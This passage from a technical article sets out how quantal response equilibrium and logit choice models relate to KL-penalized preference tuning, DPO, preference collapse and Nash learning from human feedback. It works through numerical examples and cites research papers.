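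Repeated responses don't always lead to the equilibrium. With λ = 2, the same calculation cycles permanently, with Row alternating between playing Up about 60% and nearly 100% of the time, on either side of the equilibrium rate of 86%. In this game, convergence starts to fail at a λ of about 1.7. To find the equilibrium, Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, recommend starting from the uniform probabilities at λ = 0 and following the curve of equilibria as λ changes. Economists sometimes treat a higher λ as the result of more experience, but *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) suggests that in some games repeated logit responses converge well only when λ is below some limit, and that this may limit what experience can achieve.

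### What the payoffs add

Doubling every payoff in a game has the same effect on choices as doubling the precision λ, so the two can't be separated using choices alone. The same problem arises with precision and the reward gap in raters' votes. In a game, an experimenter can solve it by setting the payoffs in money. A given set of logit equilibrium probabilities then corresponds to a single λ, unless players choose uniformly. Developers can't do the same for raters, because the value of an answer to a rater is what they want to learn. Even in games, the estimate assumes that players care only about the money. Goeree and colleagues also see no reason to expect a λ estimated in one experiment to predict well in another with different subjects and payment rules.

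A researcher can estimate λ without solving for the fixed point. They calculate each option's expected payoff against the observed choice frequencies, then fit a logit curve to each player's choices. Bland and Turocy point out that this replaces the game with a separate decision problem for each player. Without the equilibrium condition, the payoffs no longer respond to anyone's behaviour, so this is an ordinary random utility model.

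The two methods can give different estimates of λ. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, simulated 100 datasets of 50 plays each from a matching pennies game with a 4 in place of the 9 and a true λ of 1.5. The average estimate was 1.50 with the fixed-point method and 1.35 with the shortcut, and the shortcut gave the lower estimate in 86 of the 100 datasets. Each method's estimates had a spread of about 0.8, much larger than the difference between the methods, so a single small dataset gives only an imprecise estimate of λ with either one.

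Games can also have several equilibria at the same λ, whereas a logit chooser facing fixed values has only one set of probabilities. In an example from Goeree and colleagues, two people choose how much effort to put into a joint project. Low effort pays 0.6 whatever the other person does. High effort pays 1.2 if the other person also makes a high effort and 0.2 if not. If the other person chooses high effort with probability p, the advantage of high effort is p − 0.4, and in a symmetric equilibrium

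$$p = \sigma\big(\lambda(p - 0.4)\big)$$

At λ = 1, the only solution is 53%. At λ = 10, there are three, at about 2%, 33% and 99.7%. The middle one is unstable, because a small change in either direction leads both players to respond in ways that move them further from it. Predicting whether the project succeeds then requires knowing what the players expect of each other, as well as the payoffs and the precision.

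### Noise added to payoffs

*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) distinguishes two ways of defining the response functions. One, the structural form, adds a random term to each expected payoff, as in a random utility model. If these terms are independent Gumbel noise, the result is again the logit formula.

The random term may be an error of perception, or it may be a real part of the payoff that only the player can see, such as a dislike of one option that day. In the second case nobody makes a mistake, and the QRE is an ordinary equilibrium among players with private information. The game theorist John Harsanyi used private disturbances of this kind in 1973 to explain why players might appear to randomize, but he was interested in the limit as they shrink to nothing, while McKelvey and Palfrey kept them at a fixed size. *Structure and Uncertainty* (Signorino,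 2003) describes a similar ambiguity in statistical models of choice, where researchers attribute the randomness either to factors missing from their model or to people's misperceptions and slips. So neither the label "quantal" nor a good Bradley-Terry fit establishes that a response is a mistake.

The structural form needs restrictions on the noise. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that without them QRE can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any game. Goeree and colleagues show how with a single player choosing between two options worth 1 and 2. The option worth 2 has no noise, while the noise on the option worth 1 is +2 with 90% probability and −18 otherwise. The noise averages zero, but the player picks the worse option 90% of the time.

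With three or more options, even less contrived noise can make a player choose a worse option more often than a better one. Take options worth 1, 2 and 3, with independent normal noise that has a standard deviation of 10 for the first and 0.1 for the other two. The player chooses the first option 42% of the time, the third 58%, and the second practically never. The noise in the second and third options is too small for the second to overtake the third, while the first sometimes gets a positive error large enough to overtake both. This can't happen if the noise treats all options alike, meaning that swapping the options' labels leaves the joint distribution of the noise terms unchanged. The noise terms may still be correlated.

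### Rules for the response function

Instead of restricting the noise, Goeree and colleagues' second approach restricts the response function and doesn't ask where the randomness comes from. A regular response function satisfies four axioms:

- Interiority: the player gives every option some probability.
- Continuity: the probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs.
- Responsiveness: raising the payoff of one option, with the others held fixed, raises its probability.
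- Monotonicity: an option with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability than one with a lower payoff.

A regular QRE is a fixed point of functions that satisfy all four conditions. Logit qualifies, but so do some rules that no additive noise can produce. One is Luce's power rule, which makes choice probabilities proportional to payoffs raised to the power λ. These probabilities depend only on the ratios of payoffs, so doubling every payoff leaves them unchanged. Goeree and colleagues argue that this is sometimes more realistic, because people are much more likely to make a 25-cent error when hundreds of dollars are at stake than when pennies are. In the matching pennies game above, the power rule with λ = 1 has an exact solution in which Row chooses Up 75% of the time and Column chooses Left 25% of the time.

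The axioms make predictions without any formula for the response function. Up pays Row more whenever Column chooses Left more than 10% of the time, and Right pays Column more whenever Row chooses Up more than half the time. By monotonicity, Row must choose Up more than 50% of the time, and Column must choose Left between 10% and 50% of the time. This excludes 80% of the possible pairs of probabilities. Logit players with different precisions can produce any of the remaining pairs. If both players have the same λ, the possible pairs form a single curve, and the table of equilibria above lists points on it.

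The axioms also imply the own-payoff effect. If Row's payoff of 9 rises to 12, Row must choose Up more often, and Column must respond by choosing Left less often. Suppose instead that Row did not choose Up more often. Column would then have no reason to choose Left less often, so Up's expected payoff to Row would be higher than before. Responsiveness would then require Row to choose Up more often, which is a contradiction.

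Later definitions don't always keep all four axioms. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) requires response functions to be continuous and monotonic and to give every option some probability, but leaves out responsiveness. These three axioms are enough for an equilibrium to exist, but the argument for the own-payoff effect also needs responsiveness.

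### Noise as part of the objective

Logit choice can also be derived without assuming errors. Suppose a player chooses probabilities to maximize the expected payoff plus a bonus, equal to 1/λ times the entropy of those probabilities, a standard measure of how spread out they are. The best probabilities are then exactly the logit ones. The bonus is a regularizer, a term added to an objective to keep the solution away from extremes.

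Other regularizers give other response functions. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024) mentions the log barrier, which adds the sum of the logarithms of the choice probabilities to the player's objective. The resulting response differs most from logit when one option is much better. With two options, a payoff gap of 10 and a weight of 1 on the regularizer, a logit player picks the worse option about once in 22,000 choices, and a log-barrier player picks it about once in 11.

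*Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Shukla, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) starts from the regularized objective. It defines a generalized quantal response equilibrium as a state in which every player maximizes a smooth, regularized expected payoff given what the others do, and proves that one exists under mild conditions. A later version, *Efficient Decentralized Learning of Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), emphasizes that each player can have a different regularizer. It also gives an algorithm by which players can learn the equilibrium from noisy reports of repeated play, with convergence guarantees when the equilibrium is unique.

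*Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) extends the correspondence between the regularized and random utility descriptions beyond logit to a much broader class of noise distributions, including ones in which the noise terms are not independent and identically distributed. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) proposes a version of QRE for strategic interactions between people and AI systems.

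### Three models compared

Quantal response and random utility models share a formula in the logit case, so they are easy to confuse. They differ in what they take as given and in what would contradict them.

| | Bradley-Terry | Random utility | QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | A rater, or a pool of raters, comparing two answers | A person, or a population, choosing from a menu | Every player in a game |
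| Are the values fixed? | Yes | Yes | No, they depend on the other players' probabilities |
| What the noise is | A logistic curve, with no particular source | A random term added to each value | A response function, which may come from a random term or a regularizer |
| What consistency is required | Log odds sum to zero around every loop of answers | One set of values and one noise distribution account for all the choices | Each player's beliefs match the others' actual probabilities |

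A rater who labels a pair of answers is a quantal responder because they choose the better answer more often than the worse one. That alone doesn't put the rater in an equilibrium. How good the answers are doesn't depend on what other raters choose, so the rater doesn't need correct beliefs about other people's behaviour. If a developer uses the votes to define a preference game, the players are the policies that supply the answers, not the raters.

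Payment rules can change this. Suppose two raters would each choose A over B 70% of the time, which at a precision of 1 means that each values A 0.85 more than B. The developer now pays each of them a bonus worth 1 unit if they agree. If the other rater chooses A with probability p, the bonus adds 2p − 1 to the advantage of choosing A, so the raters are playing a game. In its logit QRE, each chooses A 81% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their votes would give a reward gap of 1.48, although each rater still values A only 0.85 more than B.

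## In what sense is a KL-penalized model a noisy chooser?

A player who maximizes expected payoff plus an entropy bonus follows the logit rule, as the previous section explained. The KL-penalized objective that developers use to tune language models has nearly the same form. Its solution is a logit rule in which each answer is also weighted by its probability under the reference policy.

### Solving the objective

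For a single prompt, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\tau}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take the logarithm of the formula and rearrange it, which gives $r(y) = \tau \log[\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)] + \tau \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the objective produces an identity that appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026):

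$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tau \log Z - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z doesn't depend on the policy π, and the divergence on the right is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the unique best policy, and any other policy scores lower by τ times its divergence from π*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by differentiating the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for maximizing under a constraint.

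The formula is easiest to read in log odds. For any two answers A and B,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\tau}$$

Tuning adds the reward gap between two answers, divided by τ, to the reference policy's log odds. If the reference policy gives every answer the same probability, those log odds are zero and the tuned model follows logit choice with precision 1/τ.

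When the reference policy is not uniform, the tuned policy still follows a logit rule, but with adjusted values. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the KL penalty into an entropy bonus and the average log probability of the answers under the reference policy. The tuned policy therefore behaves like a logit chooser who values each answer at $r(y) + \tau \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. If the reference policy gives A 20% and B 80%, then at τ = 1, A's reward must exceed B's by 1.39 for the tuned policy to choose them equally often. At τ = 0.1, the required gap is only 0.14, so the reference policy matters less as τ falls.

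Because of this adjustment, the tuned policy can break monotonicity, one of the axioms for a regular quantal response, which requires that a better answer be chosen more often than a worse one. In this example, if τ is 1 and A's reward exceeds B's by 0.85, the policy still chooses A only 37% of the time. Raising A's reward does still raise A's probability.

### A chooser who pays for information

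Economists have a model of human choice that leads to almost the same formula. In rational inattention, a person can learn which option is better, but learning is costly, so they decide how much to find out. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applies the model to raters. Write ω for the facts that determine which answer is better, and $\pi(a \mid \omega)$ for the probability of choosing answer a when the facts are ω. The rater maximizes

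$$\mathbb{E}[u(a,\omega)] - \kappa\, I(\omega; a)$$

where u is the payoff, κ is the cost of information and I is the mutual information between the facts and the choice, a measure of how much the choice depends on the facts. The economists Matějka and McKay showed that the solution has the form

$$\pi(a \mid \omega) \propto \bar\pi(a)\, e^{u(a,\omega)/\kappa}$$

where $\bar\pi(a)$ is the rater's own average probability of choosing a, taken over all the situations they might face.

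The match with KL-penalized tuning is close because mutual information is the average KL divergence between the rater's behaviour in each situation and their overall behaviour. The coefficient κ takes the place of τ, and the rater's average behaviour takes the place of the reference policy. But a developer fixes the reference policy before tuning, whereas the rater's average behaviour both influences their choices and depends on them.

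Suppose, for example, that a rater knows the longer of two answers is better in 70% of comparisons, the better answer is worth 1 unit more, and κ is 1. The best strategy is to pick the longer answer 97% of the time when it is better and 84% of the time when it is worse, or 93% of the time overall. With a fixed 50/50 default and the same κ, the rater would pick it 73% of the time when it is better and 27% when it is worse. If the longer answer were better in more than about 73% of comparisons, the rater would do best to always choose it without reading. A preference for length can therefore come from sensibly saving effort, but it leads to mistakes on pairs where the shorter answer is better.

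### Who sets the noise

In the rational inattention model, κ describes a limit on the person, whereas τ is chosen by a developer. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that a KL penalty is equivalent to a cap on the divergence from the reference policy, and treats that cap as an input to the tuning method. For example, if the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.85, setting τ to 1 gives the same policy as capping the divergence at 0.08.

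A tuned model that gives the worse answer 30% of the time may still distinguish between the two answers. The same network, tuned on the same rewards with a smaller τ, would give the better answer almost every time. A person who picks the worse answer 30% of the time through inattention has no such setting to change. Developers keep τ above zero to stop tuning from exploiting the reward model's errors. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, since updated), Lambert notes that such over-optimization can produce nonsensical text, and that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026.

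A network's limits don't necessarily make its choices noisier. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies tasks where each answer earns 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. As τ falls, the formula's target approaches the reference policy with the invalid answers removed and the valid ones in their original proportions. If a network can't represent that distribution, the paper predicts qualitatively that training with a small τ will push it towards policies that it can represent and that nearly always give valid answers. These policies tend to repeat a few answers. At small τ, the network's limits would therefore make its choices less random, whereas limited attention makes a person's choices more random.

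### Running the formula backwards

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same solution in reverse. The rearranged formula expresses the reward through the policy. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, the term containing Z cancels, so the Bradley-Terry probability becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

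A developer can fit this directly to the votes by adjusting the policy, with no separate reward model. The policy's implied reward for an answer is τ times the logarithm of the factor by which tuning has multiplied that answer's probability. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that this reward is undefined for answers the reference policy never gives and unreliable for those it gives very rarely.

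DPO and a reward model with a KL penalty have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model fits and training succeeds. With either method, if all ten raters choose A over B, the reward gap that best explains the votes is infinite, and the best policy never gives B, whatever the value of τ. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) note in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed an alternative loss to keep the penalty effective when votes are this one-sided.

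### Combining the two kinds of noise

Suppose the true difference in value between A and B is Δ, and raters choose with precision b. A Bradley-Terry model that fixes precision at 1 learns a reward gap of bΔ. Tuning then shifts the policy's log odds by

$$\frac{b\,\Delta}{\tau}$$

The two kinds of noise affect the policy only through the ratio b/τ. If Δ is 1, b is 1.7, τ is 1 and the reference policy gives each response half the time, the trained policy gives A 85% of the time. Halving the raters' precision lowers this to 70%, and so does doubling τ. Noisier raters therefore have the same effect as a stronger penalty. Since votes alone don't determine b, a developer who sets τ to 0.1 doesn't know how closely the policy will follow true value.

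The votes determine the policy once τ and the reference policy are fixed. The table shows the policy's probability of choosing A for three reference policies when raters prefer A 70% to 30%.

| τ | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 20% | Reference gives A 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 23% | 83% |
| 1 | 70% | 37% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 58% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.92% | 99.99% |

The policy exactly matches the raters' split if τ is 1 and the reference is even. With the 20% reference, a τ of about 0.38 would also give 70%, but a pair with a different vote or reference probability would need a different τ. At τ = 0.1, the reference policy has little effect and the trained policy almost never gives the minority's answer.

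According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, developers typically set τ between 0.01 and 0.1. This raises the odds of the vote to a power between 10 and 100. An 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% at τ = 0.1, and even a 51/49 split becomes 98% at τ = 0.01. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the KL penalty prevents collapse onto a single answer, because every answer the reference policy allows keeps some probability. That is true, but the proof holds even when that probability is one in a million.

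The ratio b/τ describes the result of many votes on each pair. With few votes, noise also creates reward gaps where none exist. If ten raters choose by tossing coins, there is a 34% chance of a split at least as lopsided as seven to three. If the reward were fitted to that pair alone, a model tuned with τ = 0.1 would almost always choose the response that won by chance. Fitting a reward model to thousands of prompts averages out some of these accidents, but not all.

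The ratio is a single number only if raters are equally precise on every pair. Xing argues that precision usually varies, because some differences are easy to see and others take effort to find. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 unit on each of two prompts, with b = 3 on the first and b = 0.5 on the second, where B contains a subtle factual error. If the reference policy is equally likely to give either answer and τ = 1, the tuned policy gives A 95% of the time on the first prompt and 62% on the second. The penalty is in effect six times as strong on the second prompt. Lowering τ for every prompt would offset this on average but would also magnify any bias that raters share.

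### Preference collapse

A developer might want the policy to give each answer as often as people prefer it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the standard objective doesn't achieve this even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they called preference collapse, tuning practically eliminates the minority's answer.

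A small τ is one cause of collapse, but Xiao and colleagues concentrated on the reference policy, which can produce collapse even at τ = 1. For each prompt, they drew two answers and compared their probabilities under the reference policy. With the language model Llama-2-7B, one answer was very often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspected that differences in length were responsible. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token has a probability of 50%, an answer that is 20 tokens longer is about a million times less probable. At τ = 1, a vote of 70 to 30 multiplies the odds by only 2.3, which barely changes a ratio that large.

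*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* applies the name to a different case, in which developers remove the penalty and the policy always gives the answer with the highest reward. Both cases follow from the log-odds formula, one when the first term is extreme and the other when the second term is.

### Matching the vote

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make the best policy match the raters, with each answer's probability proportional to $e^{r}$. This is Luce's formula applied to all possible answers. In Dumoulin and colleagues' interpretation, if raters follow Luce's formula, a reward model learns the logarithm of an implicit distribution over answers, and the matching policy is that distribution.

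The derivation starts with an unknown function R that adds a bonus depending on an answer's own probability. The policy maximizes the sum of $\pi_i (r_i + R(\pi_i))$ over all answers i, with the probabilities summing to one. At the maximum, the derivative must be the same for every answer:

$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) = \text{constant}$$

Matching requires $r_i$ to equal $\log \pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this and noticing that $R + \pi R'$ is the derivative of $\pi R$ gives

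$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\log\pi + \text{constant}$$

and integrating gives

$$R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ add the same amount to every policy's score, so they don't affect which one is best. The average of −log π is the entropy. Matching therefore requires an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 and no term favouring a reference policy. Apart from a constant, this bonus is equivalent to the KL penalty with τ = 1 and a uniform reference. The proof assumes that the network can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the best one.

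The method could fail badly when applied directly to language models. OPT-1.3B produced unreadable text, with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Perplexity is lower when a model gives its own tokens higher probabilities. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is the number of possible answers. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens, and almost all are gibberish. Even if each gibberish string has a low reward, together they can account for most of the probability.

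The researchers responded by applying the entropy bonus only to answers that are likely enough under the reference policy and keeping a KL penalty for the rest. To test the change, they drew two answers to each test prompt and computed the KL divergence between the policy's and the reward model's preferences within the pair. Zero would be a perfect match. In 2024, the revised method reduced the average divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

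In the Llama experiment with the 2.23 to 1.57 improvement, the method also raised average answer length from 108 to 254 tokens and perplexity from 4.82 to 5.64, and lowered output entropy from 1.05 to 0.79. It was meant to encourage varied answers, but measured by entropy it made them less varied. The divergence compares the policy with a reward model, so it can't show whether the policy came closer to what people prefer.

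Preference matching has the same target as inclusive learning. Both match individual strings rather than opinions, so both favour opinions that can be phrased in many ways.

### Separating diversity from the reference policy

Slocum and colleagues took a more flexible approach, which they call Soft Preference Learning. The KL penalty uses one coefficient both to reward variety and to keep the policy near the reference. They give the entropy bonus its own weight, α, and leave τ as the weight on staying close to the reference, so the log odds become

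$$\frac{\tau}{\alpha}\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\alpha}$$

Setting α equal to τ recovers the standard objective. In the earlier example, the vote is 70/30 for A and the reference policy assigns A a probability of 20%. With τ = 0.1, the standard method produces A 99.92% of the time. Raising α to 1 while leaving τ at 0.1 lowers this to 67%, close to A's 70% share of the vote.

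In tests on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, the method increased variety with less loss of quality than the usual remedy of sampling each token more randomly. Some kinds of variety also helped with school mathematics questions. On the hardest problems, with 128 attempts at each, the method solved 10% more than DPO, but DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Quality peaked when α was between the standard setting and 1, and the researchers suggest that noise in the votes may explain the decline at higher values.

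Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to reward maximization itself, which the KL penalty merely counteracts, and proposes dividing each answer's reward by its probability so that rare good answers count for more. The log-odds formula is consistent with both explanations. Without a penalty, the policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, so maximizing reward does reduce variety. But the penalty can restore variety only by pulling the policy back towards the reference, which may itself be lopsided.

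When a program can check answers, another option is to preserve the variety among correct ones. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers but lets the policy abandon incorrect ones. On several mathematics datasets, this gave higher accuracy than a standard KL penalty of similar strength. This approach avoids the question of matching raters, because the correctness of a proof or a sum doesn't depend on their judgments.

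### Should a model match its raters?

Whether a developer should want a 70/30 policy depends on why the raters split. If seven raters prefer A and three prefer B, the policy gives the minority's view a share of the answers. But if all ten would choose A after a careful reading and three chose B by mistake, the policy gives the worse answer 30% of the time.

A small τ is an advantage when raters' mistakes are random slips. Slocum and colleagues compare it to majority voting, which cancels out random errors. If each rater independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, an observer with no prior opinion who sees A lead by ten votes should put the odds on A at (7/3)^10, or 99.98%, which is the probability the policy gives A at τ = 0.1. But a seven-to-three vote is a lead of only four, after which the observer should be 97% sure. The policy at τ = 0.1 is therefore more confident than ten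 such votes justify, though it favors the answer more likely to be better. None of this holds if the raters share a bias, since their errors are then not independent.

Matching satisfies fewer users than always giving the majority's choice, even when the disagreement is real. If 70% of users prefer A and 30% prefer B, a model that always gives A satisfies 70% of them, while one that randomly gives A 70% of the time and B otherwise satisfies 58% on average. The reason to match must therefore be that it represents minority views or that variety is valuable. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts with no single correct answer.

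In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) suggests deciding this by asking why a developer should pay attention to raters at all. Under the extension model, raters apply the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to examine. OpenAI's InstructGPT project mostly worked this way, and set a soft threshold of 75% agreement with its researchers when selecting raters. Under this model, disagreement is noise, and a majority verdict is usually enough.

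Under the evidence model, raters help establish a fact. If the fact is the correct dose of a medicine, the majority verdict is again a reasonable summary. If it is whether a community finds a word offensive, the developer is also trying to learn how opinions vary, and Coyne argues that the data should preserve that variation. Under the authority model, raters act as a small legislature whose authority comes from representing the public. This might apply to whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy. Coyne says that the way to count such votes has to be decided on grounds of fairness, with majority rule as a starting point.

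Coyne's argument about how developers collect and combine votes also applies to τ. A developer can carefully record that 70% of a community finds a word offensive, then tune with τ = 0.1 and produce a model that treats the matter as settled. With τ = 1, the model can treat a settled question, such as a medical dose, as open. A single coefficient can't suit both cases, which supports Coyne's recommendation to use separate procedures for different kinds of judgment.

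### The same formula as a model of people

KL penalties can also describe how people choose. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts with networks trained to imitate human players. These networks predict human moves well but tend to play worse than the experts they copy, apparently because they don't plan ahead. Search programs plan ahead but often make moves that no person would. The paper combines the two with a search that maximizes expected results minus a penalty for departing from the imitating network, called the anchor. The anchor serves as the reference policy and can be thought of as a player's habits, with the search as the player's calculation.

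The chess experiments used networks trained on about 10 million online games at each of three skill levels. Adding search raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 51.1% to 51.3% for the weakest group and from 53.2% to 54.3% for the strongest. In Go, it raised the share for professional games from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, but well above the standard error of about 0.1 points in all but the weakest chess group. With some settings, the network with search predicted human moves better than the imitating network alone and beat it in more than 90% of games.

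The best penalty weight was lower for stronger chess players, as one would expect if better players rely more on calculation and less on habit. Researchers can learn something about people from the weight here because they can test which settings best predict human moves. The chess and Go programs measure the divergence in the opposite direction from the tuning objective, so their optimum resembles the exponential formula but is not identical to it.

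Diplomacy is a strategy game in which seven players move at the same time, and in this version they can't talk to each other. Each simulated player maximized expected payoff minus τ times the divergence from the anchor. This has the same form as the tuning objective, but the payoffs depend on everyone else's choices. If the anchor gives every move the same probability, the result is a quantal response equilibrium. If the anchor imitates people, the equilibrium is still noisy but also favors the moves people tend to make.

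With τ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as imitation alone and scored 1.4 times as much in games against imitating opponents. With τ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more and predicted human orders about 6% better than search without an anchor. In Diplomacy, unlike chess and Go, search didn't clearly improve on imitation at predicting people. The main experiments compare the combined method with imitation alone and with search alone, so they don't isolate how much a human anchor improves on a uniform one, which gives ordinary logit noise.

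## What does a regularized equilibrium mean when raters are noisy?

In the Diplomacy experiments, each simulated player's payoff depended on what the others did. Tuning on human preferences can have the same structure. A developer can score each answer by how often raters would prefer it to an answer from another copy of the model, instead of giving it a reward. The two copies are then players in a game, and the tuned policy is an equilibrium of that game. Rater noise changes this equilibrium differently than it changes the reward-maximizing policy, and in several cases a short calculation gives the exact change.

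### The preference game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed this approach. They begin with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two answers, y and y′, and estimates the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a randomly chosen person prefers y. The two probabilities for a pair must sum to one, but they don't have to satisfy the cycle condition. In the preference game, each of two players chooses a policy, and the first player's payoff is the chance that a random rater prefers its answer:

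$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

The second player receives the remainder, so the payoffs sum to 1. Because the rules treat both players alike, there is an equilibrium in which they use the same policy. The developer deploys that policy, which wins at least half the time against any other.

The regularized version adds the KL penalty. Each player pays τ times the divergence of its own policy from the reference policy, and the other player receives that amount:

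$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Against a fixed opponent, this is the KL-penalized objective from the previous section with an answer's win rate in place of its reward, so the best reply has the same exponential form. At the equilibrium the opponent uses the same policy, which gives a fixed-point condition:

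$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \frac{P(y \succ \pi^*)}{\tau} + \text{constant}$$

Here P(y ≻ π*) is the win rate of answer y against answers drawn from π*. The policy appears on both sides because an answer's win rate depends on what the policy usually produces.

Only one policy satisfies the condition. Suppose that $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ both did. Subtract one equation from the other, multiply by $\pi_1(y) - \pi_2(y)$ and add up over all answers. The left side becomes the divergence of $\pi_1$ from $\pi_2$ plus the divergence of $\pi_2$ from $\pi_1$. The right side becomes

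$$\frac{1}{\tau}\big[P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_1) + P(\pi_2 \succ \pi_2) - P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - P(\pi_2 \succ \pi_1)\big] = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big[\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - 1\Big] = 0$$

Both divergences are therefore zero, so the policies are identical. Munos and colleagues give a more general proof that also rules out equilibria in which the players use different policies. Without the penalty there can be many equilibria. For example, if raters split evenly between two answers, any mixture of the two is an equilibrium.

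### Three groups of raters

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference from reward maximization with three types of rater and three answers. Type 1 prefers B to A, type 2 prefers A to C, and type 3 prefers C to B. Each type has no preference on the other two pairs and chooses at random. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, raters choose B over A 65% of the time, A over C 67.5% of the time, and C over B 67.5% of the time.

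A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair gives A the highest reward, 0.03 above C and 0.07 above B. Without a penalty, the reward-maximizing policy always gives A. With a penalty weight of τ = 0.01 and a uniform reference policy, it gives A 96% of the time. The unregularized equilibrium gives A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%. Every answer wins exactly half its comparisons against that mixture, so no policy can beat it. If the shares of the rater types change slightly, to 36%, 32% and 32%, the unpenalized reward maximizer switches from always giving A to always giving B, while the equilibrium moves only to 32% A, 32% B and 36% C.

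Munos and colleagues believe the mixture is better aligned with the diversity of people's preferences. It is certainly more stable, but it doesn't represent the groups in proportion. In the 30/35/35 population, the 30% who favour B over A get B 35% of the time, and the 35% who favour C over B get C only 30% of the time. An answer's share depends on how lopsided the vote is between the other two.

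If 51% of raters prefer A to every alternative, the unregularized equilibrium always gives A, despite the disagreement. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that mixing becomes necessary when no answer wins a majority against all the others. This is true even without a KL penalty (τ = 0), so some of the randomness in an equilibrium policy may come from circular majorities, and a developer can't remove that part by lowering the penalty.

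The equilibrium also handles duplicates better than reward maximization does. In an earlier example, 60% of raters preferred A to B, and adding C, a copy of B with a typo, made the Bradley-Terry model put B ahead of A by 0.30. With an even reference policy and τ = 0.1, reward maximization gives B 95% of the time. A still wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so the unregularized equilibrium always gives A, and the regularized one gives A 64% of the time, B 31% and C 5%. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit, its rewards depend on which answers the developer sampled for comparison, whereas an ideal preference model estimates each pair's probability separately.

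### Is it a quantal response equilibrium?

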